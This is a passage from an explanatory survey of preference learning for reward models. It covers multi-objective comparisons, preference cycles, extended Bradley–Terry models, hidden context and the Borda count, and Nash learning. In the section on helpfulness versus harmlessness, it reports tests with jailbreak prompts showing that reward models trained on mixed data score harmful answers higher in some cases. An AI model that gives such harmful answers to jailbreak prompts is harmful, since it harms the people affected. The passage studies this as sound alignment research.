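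Agreement, which Whitfill and Slocum consider misleading, was therefore the most useful sign. But RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick out the better answer, and agreement can help with that simply by showing which labels are reliable. The benchmark doesn't test whether the reward model would give up two well-spelled answers for one safe piece of medical advice. Four annotators would presumably agree about a spelling error as well as about unsafe advice, so their agreement wouldn't show which matters more.

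## Why do comparisons fail when a task has several objectives?

Suppose the coffee robot makes two deliveries. The fast run takes 20 seconds but spills some of the coffee, while the careful run takes 60 seconds and spills nothing. Even someone who has watched both closely may not know which to choose, because one is faster and the other is safer. They first have to decide how many extra seconds it is worth taking to avoid a spill. This conflict lies within a single pair, but similar trade-offs also arise between different prompts.

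One run *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither of these runs dominates the other, but a run that took 20 seconds and spilled nothing would dominate both. When neither run dominates, which one is better depends on the person judging. Someone who hates stains may prefer the careful run. Someone else may find the two equally good, which is *indifference*. A third person may be unwilling to call either run better or to call them equal, which makes the runs *incomparable* for that person.

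A small improvement to one run can show whether a person is indifferent or finds the runs incomparable. Suppose the robot completes the careful run in 50 seconds instead of 60. An indifferent person should now prefer the careful run, because they considered the two runs equally good before the improvement. A person who found the runs incomparable may still be unable to choose.

### What a forced choice records

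If the person can only answer "the fast run is better" or "the careful run is better", they have to pick one, and the program records a full win, just as it would if that run had been better in every respect. If they pick each run half the time, the reward model gives both the same return. It therefore predicts that they would prefer the 50-second careful run to the fast one, although they may still be unable to choose.

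Leaving out the pairs that people can't compare, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids false wins but can also remove the information about how people trade one objective against another. Suppose a person gives a clear answer only when one run is at least as fast and as safe as the other, and better on one of the two. A reward that gives 90% of the weight to speed picks the right winner in every remaining pair, and so does one that gives 90% to safety. The reward model still assigns a single number to each run, so its scores imply a trade-off between speed and safety that the person never made.

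Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that refusing to choose is rational and informative, since it shows where objectives conflict. They cite Robert Aumann, who objected in 1962 to forcing a decision on someone who can't choose, and several behavioural studies. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others, people who could defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to decide. Some of that consistency could come from leaving out the hardest choices, but a developer who wants reliable labels may benefit either way.

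### How one evaluator can go round in circles

With three objectives, a person can answer every question firmly and still leave the reward model with nothing to learn. Suppose three runs of the robot have these scores, where higher is better:

| Run | Speed | Safety | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a person compares runs A, B and C on speed, safety and quietness, and prefers whichever run is better on more of these objectives. A beats B on speed and safety, B beats C on speed and quietness, and C beats A on safety and quietness. The person applies the same rule each time, but the preferences form a cycle. No single reward can reproduce them, because R(A) would have to be greater than R(B), R(B) greater than R(C), and R(C) greater than R(A).

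We can work out what the Bradley–Terry model does with these answers. If the person judges each pair once, the loss is

ln(1 + e^−x) + ln(1 + e^−y) + ln(1 + e^−z),

where x = R(A) − R(B), y = R(B) − R(C) and z = R(C) − R(A). The three gaps always add up to zero. Since the function ln(1 + e^−x) curves upwards everywhere, the average of the three losses can't be lower than the loss at the average gap, which is ln 2. The total is therefore lowest, at 3 ln 2 or about 2.08, when all three gaps are zero. If we raise A's return by 1, the losses become 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31, for a total of 2.32.

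The fitted reward model therefore rates all three runs as equal and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, even if the person gives the same three answers every time. The fit would be the same if the runs were identical or if the person chose by tossing a coin. Raising A's speed score from 3 to 30 wouldn't change it, since A would still win and lose the same comparisons.

The result also depends on how often the program asks about each pair. Suppose the person's judgement stays the same, but the program asks about A and B three times and about the other two pairs once each. The best fit now puts A 0.64 above C and C 0.64 above B. This ranks A as the best run and predicts a 65% chance that it beats C, although the person always prefers C to A.

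Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split a set of preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part made up of cycles. A single reward can represent only the first part, which is zero in the example with one answer per pair.

A person who applies fixed weights to the scores never produces a cycle, except by mistake. The weights reduce each run's scores to one total, and totals can always be ranked. Cycles come from rules such as choosing the run that wins on more objectives, or from weights that change between comparisons.

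### Noise or conflict?

It is hard to tell how often people produce such cycles, partly because carelessness can produce the same pattern. Someone who compares three options by tossing a coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a different explanation for cycles in the choices of language models. A model may switch between several consistent orderings. For example, it may rank three options A, B, C from best to worst in one ordering and B, C, A in another. If it uses each ordering half the time, independently for every question, it prefers A to B in half of its answers, B to C in all of them, and C to A in half. A quarter of all sets of three answers are then cycles, the same share as if it had tossed a coin for each answer.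 The overall rate of cycles therefore doesn't show whether an evaluator is careless or has conflicting priorities, but repeated answers to the same questions do, because the switching evaluator always prefers B to C and the coin tosser doesn't. A person who thinks of safety during one question and speed during the next would produce the same pattern as the switching model.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most of the cycles in such data are noise. Removing them improved answer selection, model ranking and fine-tuning. These gains are useful to a developer, but they are weak evidence that the cycles were noise. A single reward can't represent a cycle, so removing cycles could make a reward easier to fit whether they came from mistakes or from real conflicts between objectives.

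*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles on purpose from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates language model answers separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Each case has three answers to the same prompt, where A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. The four sets contain 216 to 363 cases each. They show that real answers can have the conflicting strengths that make cycles possible, but not how often people's choices would form a cycle, because the researchers chose which criterion decided each pair.

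In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), some of the sets also contain a fourth answer that beats the other three on every criterion. An ordinary reward model can get at most five of the six pairs right, because it has to break the cycle somewhere. Models designed to represent cycles first learned to recognise the dominant answer, reaching 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle, reaching 100%. A version that represented each answer with only two numbers failed to learn the cycle. But even when a model predicts a cycle perfectly, a developer can't tell from it which of the three answers the system should give.

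### Four possible answers

Drago and colleagues propose letting people answer that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. People can also fail to compare two trajectories because the question is unclear or they haven't seen enough. The theory leaves these cases out and treats "incomparable" only as a sign of conflict.

A model of such answers should make "first better" the most likely answer when the first trajectory is far better on every objective, and "second better" the most likely when the second is. It should make "equally good" the most likely when the two are equal on every objective, and "incomparable" the most likely when each is far better than the other on some objective. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet all these conditions and also have a convex loss.

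A loss is convex if its graph is shaped like a bowl, with no humps, so a program that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the gap between two returns, but convexity fails with four answers. In a series of pairs where the conflict gradually changes direction, the first run might start out far faster and far less safe than the second, become identical to it in the middle, and end up far safer and far slower. "Incomparable" should be the most likely answer at both ends but not in the middle. The loss for that answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so we would expect it to be low at both ends with a hump in between.

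The loss could avoid the hump only by being completely flat, since a convex curve that approaches a finite value at both ends has to be constant. The rest of the proof rules this out in four steps:

- As the most likely of four answers at the ends, "incomparable" must have a constant probability above 25%. In the middle "equally good" beats it, so that probability must be below 50%.
- The probability of "equally good" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as high there as in the middle. But it has to beat "incomparable" in the middle and lose to it at the ends.
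- At the ends, the answers "first better" and "second better" therefore share more than 50%. Neither may reach the probability of "incomparable", so both stay above zero, and by the same rule about convex curves both must be constant.
- If three of the probabilities are constant, the remaining one is too. "Equally good" is zero at the ends and would have to be zero in the middle as well, where it should be the most likely answer.

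Without convexity, a program can settle on a fit that is better than similar ones but isn't the best overall. Drago and colleagues give an upper limit for the resulting error. Part of this limit shrinks as people answer more questions, but the rest doesn't, and it grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. They also describe a procedure that finds the best overall fit for two objectives, but they leave three objectives as an open problem. The practical loss may be small, because the theory assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and developers who use neural networks for their reward models already have no guarantee of finding the best fit.

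### The extended Bradley–Terry model

To put the four answers to use, Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model. Write δ for the list of differences between the two trajectories, one per objective, and d for the number of objectives. Each answer receives a score:

- First better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ · √d · std(δ) + β

Here std is the standard deviation of the differences, which is large when the objectives disagree. α and β control how readily the person answers "equally good" or "incomparable", and γ controls how sensitive they are to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With only one objective, and α and β set so low that nobody gives the two new answers, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

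For two objectives, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the model makes these predictions:

| Difference in speed and safety | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −3) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 3) | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| (3, 0) | 30.5% | 1.5% | 11.2% | 56.8% |

In the top row, the first run is much faster and much less safe. The differences have a standard deviation of 3, so "incomparable" scores √2 · 3, or 4.24, while "equally good" scores 0.5 and each preference scores 0. The ordinary model with equal weights adds 3 and −3 to get zero, so it predicts an even split. It makes the same prediction for two identical runs, so it can't distinguish a sharp conflict from no difference.

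In the bottom row, the first run is faster and just as safe, so it dominates and the person should prefer it, but the model makes "incomparable" almost twice as likely as "first better". This error occurs because the standard deviation measures how unequal the differences are, not whether they have opposite signs, so it is the same for (6, 0) and (3, −3). With two objectives, a γ below 0.71 prevents the error. At γ = 0.5, the bottom row changes to 48% for "first better" and 31% for "incomparable", while "incomparable" in the top row falls to 70%. With three objectives, γ has to lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ both prevents the error and satisfies the original conditions.

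Even unlimited answers don't fully reveal what the person values. They determine the sum of a trajectory's utilities over all objectives, up to the usual constant, but not the size of the conflict, because doubling the conflict and halving γ gives the same predictions. For example, "incomparable" scores 4.24 both for (3, −3) with γ = 1 and for (6, −6) with γ = 0.5. With two objectives, the data also can't show which one is speed and which is safety, since swapping them doesn't change the predictions. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the same answers.

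With two objectives, the system can still find useful policies, because any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also Pareto-optimal for the person's true objectives. This means no other policy does better on one true objective without doing worse on the other. But the learned objectives may miss some more extreme trade-offs. With three objectives the guarantee is only approximate for very unequal weights, and Drago and colleagues describe their results as vacuous beyond that. They illustrate the theory in a small simulated grid world, so it remains open whether people would use the four answers as the model assumes.

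### When comparisons do work

If a person weighs the objectives in the same way every time, ordinary comparisons can recover the weights. Suppose the robot already has scores for speed and safety, and the person gives speed a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w. The fast run scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety, and the careful run scores 3 and 6. The person prefers the careful run if

3w + 6(1 − w) > 8w + 2(1 − w),

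which means that w is below 4/9, or about 0.44. One answer thus rules out roughly half of the possible weights. The program can then pick a pair whose turning point lies in the middle of the remaining range, and so on. If the person makes no mistakes, ten halvings narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to any number of objectives. The program knows the rewards for each objective but not the user's weights. It first finds the best policy for each single objective and uses the user's comparisons to pick one that they value highly. It then chooses further policies that combine the objectives in different ways, and uses more comparisons to estimate how much the user values each relative to that one. These ratios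 give a system of linear equations, which the program solves to find the weights. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

Shao and colleagues have users compare whole policies, because a single trajectory can be misleading. A policy that alternates between good and bad trips may look better or worse than a mediocre one, depending on which trip the user sees. They summarise each policy as a short list of trajectories with probabilities, so that it is easier to judge. For a trip to the airport, a user might choose between a road that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours when there is an accident, and an underground train that always takes an hour. The method is a mathematical result that assumes users' weights on the objectives are stable. Users may call two policies indistinguishable if their values are very close.

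Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested a less restrictive method, which assumes only that more of any objective is better and doesn't require fixed weights. The program estimates how much the user would value each option and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses both to pick the next option. Fifty people on Mechanical Turk compared job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. In the one minute they had for each type of question, they answered about 15 pairwise comparisons, or 8 to 10 questions that asked them to rank or group the offers. All the question types led to similarly good jobs. Most participants preferred ranking, although they found it slightly more effort.

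The researchers then gave two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam a real problem. A simulation had produced results for 256 ways of controlling traffic in a busy area, measured on 11 objectives such as delays and queues in different directions. After removing the dominated ones, the researchers were left with 75. The experts looked for the best setting until they were satisfied:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
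|---|---|---|
| Questions, pairwise | 22 | 20 |
| Questions, ranking | 8 | 12 |
| Time, pairwise | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Time, ranking | 1:43 | 6:14 |

About 20 comparisons were enough for the two experts to settle on one of 75 options, even with 11 objectives. But the option that satisfied them wasn't necessarily the best one. They chose the same option when ranking and different options when making pairwise comparisons. Two people are too few to tell whether ranking caused their agreement, and each expert took longer with whichever method came first.

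Robot trajectories can require far more comparisons. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated household robot that adjusts its behaviour to weights for five objectives, including speed, exploration and safety. They then estimated the weights for five scenarios, such as searching a house quietly at night, and measured how closely the estimates matched weights chosen by experts, with 1 being a perfect match. With 50 comparisons of single trajectories, the match was only 0.36, worse than giving all five objectives equal weight, which scores at least 0.45 whatever the right weights are. With 500, the match rose to 0.90.

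Comparing groups of trajectories worked much better. The robot produced each group with one set of weights, so the person could see a consistent difference between, say, a cautious style and a hurried one. With 25 comparisons between groups of two, the match was 0.94. The person watched 100 trajectories in total, the same number as in 50 comparisons of single trajectories. When people judged which trajectories suited a scenario, the group method won 65% of the time and the 50 single comparisons won 55%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

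Participants in the job and robot studies used priorities they were given, not their own. Zintgraf and colleagues described an imaginary person's wishes in words, and Hwang and colleagues provided scenarios. The experiments therefore show that a program can recover weights that someone else has fixed, but they provide less evidence that people have stable weights for conflicts they haven't thought about before.

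### Asking a different question

If people can't reliably apply stable weights, a developer can ask about each objective separately. For the coffee robot, the developer could ask "Which run was faster?" and "Which run was safer?" This removes the cycle from the earlier example. The order is A, B, C for speed; C, A, B for safety; and B, C, A for quietness. A separate reward model can learn each order without contradiction. Drago and colleagues mention two uses of this idea with language models. In Safe RLHF, people give one preference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In fine-grained feedback, they judge different categories of errors separately.

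Separate questions also allow each evaluator to judge what they know best. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps objects. Anyone can see whether it picked up the object, but it takes an expert to judge whether the grip was stable or will wear out the machine. The method fits a separate reward model for each evaluator and trains a set of policies that trade off these rewards differently. It was tested on a lunar lander, two simulated walking robots and a robot arm closing a drawer. It came closer than the other methods, on both objectives, to a system trained on the true rewards. These were simulations, so the results don't show how well people can judge one objective while ignoring the others.

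Asking people to compare runs on one objective at a time makes each question easier, but they have to answer one per objective, and their answers no longer show how to weigh the objectives against each other. Someone else has to set the weights. Adikari and colleagues leave this to the users, who choose from a set of trained policies. A developer who wants a single policy has to combine the learned rewards, and equal weights aren't necessarily neutral. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two runs' rewards partly reflects how easy the difference is to see. If 99% of people agree that one run was faster but only 75% agree that the other was safer, adding the two gaps with equal weights favours the faster run.

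Another option is to state the weights in the question. In Mu, Luan and Jia's *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the evaluator sees two segments and a list of weights, such as 70% for speed and 30% for safety, and says which segment is better under those weights. By varying the weights, the program learns a reward for each objective and trains a policy that can follow any weighting. Mu and colleagues prove that such preferences can lead to policies along the whole range of Pareto-optimal trade-offs. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as training on the true rewards, and better in two tasks, energy management and motorway driving.

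However, the evaluator in these experiments was a program, which could calculate the weighted sums exactly. Drago and colleagues object that a person would have to put numbers on both objectives before answering. The person would also need to know the units. Suppose the fast run saves 40 seconds and spills 10 millilitres. If we measure speed in seconds, the fast run is ahead by 0.7 · 40 − 0.3 · 10, or 25 points. If we measure it in minutes, the careful run is ahead by about 2.5 points. "70% for speed" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales. With this method, the program varies the weights during training and whoever uses the finished system sets them, so the evaluator doesn't choose them.

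Evaluators have the least to do when they can answer "incomparable", because they don't have to judge each objective separately or give numbers. This option doesn't settle the trade-off between objectives, but it keeps the reward model from learning a trade-off from a forced choice. The main risk is that people may choose it for other reasons, such as not paying attention or finding the clips too similar to tell apart. The program would then wrongly treat those answers as conflicts between objectives. A developer could reduce this risk by adding "I can't tell" as a separate answer.

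Someone still has to choose a policy from the ones the system finds, and this can be the same person who called the trajectories incomparable. The Amsterdam experts faced a similar choice, since none of their 75 settings dominated another. They could see how each setting would affect traffic, and they could change their minds before the city adopted one.

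## What does a system learn when people weigh the objectives differently?

The two traffic experts in Amsterdam chose different settings when they made pairwise comparisons. A reward model usually learns from the pooled answers of many people, with no record of who gave each answer or what that person cared about. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information *hidden context*. It can be the evaluator's identity or the instructions the evaluator was following.

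One of their examples is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Students who need the grant may not be able to afford college without this information.

Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. For 60% of evaluators A is better by 3, and for the other 40% it is worse by 10. If each of them follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

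0.6 · 1/(1 + e⁻³) + 0.4 · 1/(1 + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.6 · 0.953 + 0.4 · 0.00005 ≈ 57%.

But on average A is worse by 2.2, since

0.6 · 3 − 0.4 · 10 = −2.2.

The program that fits the reward model receives only the 57% figure, so it scores A 0.29 higher than B, and a chatbot trained on this reward learns to leave out the grant. The size of the minority's loss hardly affects the result, because they already pick B almost every time. A would win 57.4% of comparisons if they lost 5 instead of 10, and 57.2% if they lost 100.

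Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, worked out how much influence each person has on the fit. They assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights then point in the direction of an average of people's own weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the average of

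p · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that they choose the first answer of a pair. This is 0.25 for someone who splits evenly, but only 0.05 for someone who picks the same answer 95% of the time. The people with the strongest preferences therefore count least.

### The reward follows the Borda count

With only two answers, the fitted reward favours whichever wins more often. With three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. Zhao and colleagues relied on this result when they treated RLHF as a voting rule.

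Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an exact equation for the fitted rewards. For every answer x,

(1/m) Σ_y p(x beats y) = (1/m) Σ_y 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))) + λ · r(x).

Here m is the number of answers and λ, suitably scaled, is the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The left side is the average win rate of x in the data, and the first term on the right is the average win rate that the reward model predicts. Both averages include x itself, with a win rate of one half. Raising r(x) slightly changes the loss in proportion to the right side minus the left, so the two sides must be equal at the best fit.

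The Borda order follows from this equation. The right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate in the data must have a higher reward.

This can produce a ranking that contradicts the majority. Suppose people always choose the answer they value more:

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
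|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 20% |

A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, and its average value is twice B's. But B gets the highest reward because everybody prefers it to C. Without a penalty, the fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the majority favours the answer with the higher average value in every pair.

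The majority could get A by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%, below A's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. The same incentive is a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

An answer's Borda count also equals its average percentile across each person's ranking. An answer can't rank lower than last for anyone, however much it harms them. This is bad for the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Percentiles limit those people's influence.

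Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking does match the average values if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for all answers. Random slips can meet these conditions, but the college example doesn't, because two groups of students disagree much more about answers that mention the grant than about others.

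### Helpful or harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers. In the other half, they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves. The third model's training data didn't include which instruction people had followed for each pair.

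They then used jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe answer and one harmful answer. The researchers also tested whether, on ordinary prompts, the models gave the higher score to the answer people had found more helpful.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer scored higher |
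|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer that does what the user asked usually counts as more helpful than a refusal. The reward model trained on both halves of the data therefore preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, even though one half came from people who were trying to avoid harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't show that the Borda count in particular is the cause, since any single score has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. It also tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

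### Why more comparisons don't help

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average reward from pooled comparisons for every population, however many comparisons it has. Two kinds of evaluator and two answers are enough for the proof. These two populations are a case of their construction:

| | B's lead over A, first half of evaluators | B's lead over A, second half | Average lead | Share preferring B |
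|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Population 2 | 13.8 | −0.69 | 6.56 | 67% |

In population 2, the first half almost always picks B and the second half picks it a third of the time, which gives two thirds overall. The comparisons from the two populations look identical, so any method has to assign both the same lead, and it will be wrong by at least 2.9 for one of them. We can make the first half's lead in population 2 as large as we like and keep the overall share at two thirds by slightly adjusting the second half's lead, so the error has no limit.

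It can even be impossible to tell from comparisons which of the two answers is better. In the college example, A wins 57% of comparisons even though it isn't the better answer. It would win the same share if all students preferred it by 0.29, in which case it would be the better answer.

The proof depends on the answers being anonymous. If the developer knew who had answered and asked each person the same question several times, they could easily tell the two halves of population 2 apart. Procaccia and colleagues also note that a mixture of evaluators can become identifiable when there are enough alternatives.

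Gölz and colleagues ask how much average value a method can lose in this way. They measure the loss as distortion, where 2 means half the achievable utility. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people follow the Bradley–Terry model with every gap in utility multiplied by a number k. A larger k means more consistent choices. If people pick their worst option over their best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6. (In the college example, k is 10 if we divide all values by 10 and count each person's worse answer as zero. A is then worth 0.18 on average and B 0.4, so choosing A gives a distortion of 2.2.)

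If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

when there are many alternatives. For k = 4.6 this is 2.34. To see why, suppose that 2.3% of users get a value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.7% get 0.01 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. The few strong preferences then exactly balance the many weak ones, and every pair splits the votes 50 to 50. The special answer is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others 0.0098, but nothing in the comparisons shows which one is special. With hundreds of answers, a method will almost certainly miss it.

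The limits for the individual methods, at k = 4.6, are as follows:

| Method | No penalty for leaving the starting model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

The penalty makes RLHF's worst case much worse because it can force a choice between answers that the reward model has ranked badly. Consider three answers X, Y and Z:

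| Answer | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average value | Wins against Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

If Z appears in the data a hundred times as often as X or Y, the fit depends almost entirely on the comparisons with Z, and Y gets a slightly higher reward than X. This matters only if the chatbot can't give answer Z. Suppose the starting model almost never writes anything like Z, so the penalty leaves only X and Y. RLHF then picks Y, which is worth about a quarter as much as X, even though 70% of users prefer X when shown both.

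These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't measure how often they occur. They know of no example where the penalty makes RLHF exponentially worse when the pairs in the data come from the model's own answers. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between two anonymous answers. The site fits the same kind of model as RLHF, so its top-ranked chatbot isn't necessarily the most useful on average.

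### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the reward model gives every answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The loss when someone prefers a to b is

− log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of fluctuation for each answer. In a second version, the reward model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced reward values.

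Comparing an answer with many others reveals how much its value varies from person to person. If it often loses to poor answers and often beats excellent ones, people must value it very differently. A developer who compared only A and B would learn nothing about this variation, because countless pairs of distributions give a 57% win rate.

In the test with helpful and harmless data, the method detected the mixture without any labels for the instructions. The answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for both together.

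To use the distributions against jailbreaks, the researchers scored each answer by its 1% quantile, the value that its reward exceeds 99% of the time. An answer that some people consider very harmful gets a low score even if others like it. With this scoring, the second version preferred the harmful answer in 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% instead of 68.2%. The improvement came entirely from using the low quantile. When the researchers used the average of each distribution, the second version preferred the harmful answer in 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model did.

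Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward but change the loss. Their sign estimator minimises the number of comparisons that the reward model gets wrong, regardless of the size of each error. If people's deviations from the average are symmetrical, so that deviations of any given size are equally common in both directions, the majority in each pair prefers the answer with the higher average value, and the estimator recovers the correct order. In the college example the deviations aren't symmetrical, and the estimator would still choose A.

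They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, using GPT-4o-mini to predict how real survey participants would choose between chatbot answers. The ordinary reward model disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8%, although the simulated preferences didn't meet the symmetry condition. The "true" preferences in this test also came from a language model, so we don't yet know whether the gain would be as large with people.

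### Policies that no alternative beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does without a reward. The developer first trains a preference model, which reads two answers together and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. The developer then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π is preferred to π′).

Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this approach also allows for cycles in people's preferences, which a single reward can't represent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example where the Borda count picked B, Nash learning picks A, because A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative.

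Gölz and colleagues' proof that this method reaches the best possible limit is short. For k = 4.6, the slope of the preference curve is 1.15 at a gap of zero, and its average slope up to the largest possible gap is 0.49. They use these two slopes to show that for any two policies x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y),

P(x is preferred to y) − 0.5 ≤ 1.15 · U(x) − 0.49 · U(y).

Let x be the Nash policy and y the best policy available. Since no policy beats the Nash policy, the left side is at least zero. So U(y) is at most 1.15/0.49, or 2.34, times U(x). The argument holds with or without the penalty, as long as both policies meet the same limit on how far they may move from the starting model.

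The method's practical advantage is less certain. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes an algorithm called Nash-MD and tests it on summaries. Nash-MD trains the policy to win comparisons against a mixture of itself and the starting model. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), summaries from one version won 59.8% of comparisons against those from a model trained with RLHF. But Nash learning trains a model to win comparisons, so this result doesn't show that people benefit more on average. In the college example, Nash learning would also leave out the grant, because A wins 57% of comparisons.

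### The worst-off group

Some researchers sort evaluators into groups with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each group and train the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Gölz and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and others, as an example.

Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing reward levels between groups, but preference comparisons determine only the differences between answers within each group. In the college example, suppose we count answer B as zero for everyone. Answer A then gives the low-income students −10, so protecting the worst-off group means choosing B. If we count A as zero instead, B gives the high-income students −3 and the low-income students +10. The high-income students are now the worst off under B, so protecting the worst-off group means choosing A. A developer has to pick a common reference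 point first, such as the starting model's answers, and the preference comparisons can't show whether that reference point is fair.

Finding the groups is also difficult. Aouad and colleagues tried the grouping step of MaxMin-RLHF on their simulated people, with five comparisons per person. Two groups gave a better estimate of the average preference than one, but three or five groups did worse than two. They suggest that each group may have had too little data, or that the procedure got stuck in a poor solution. The sign estimator did better than any of these without data on who made each comparison.

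### Different answers for different people

So far, every user has received answers from the same policy. If the chatbot could tell which students need the grant, it could give A to 60% of users and B to the rest. The average gain over giving everyone B would be 0.6 · 3 = 1.8, instead of a loss of 2.2.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, present a method for when the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, for example from account settings. Groups can overlap, which makes it hard to train separately for each combination. With 20 groups, there are over a million possible combinations, and few would have enough data. For each group, the algorithm keeps a set of answer probabilities and a weight. It answers a user from a weighted mixture of their groups' probabilities, and each comparison the user makes updates all of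 those groups.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. Each group's benchmark is the fixed mixture of answers that is best for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's size. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the penalty allows it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

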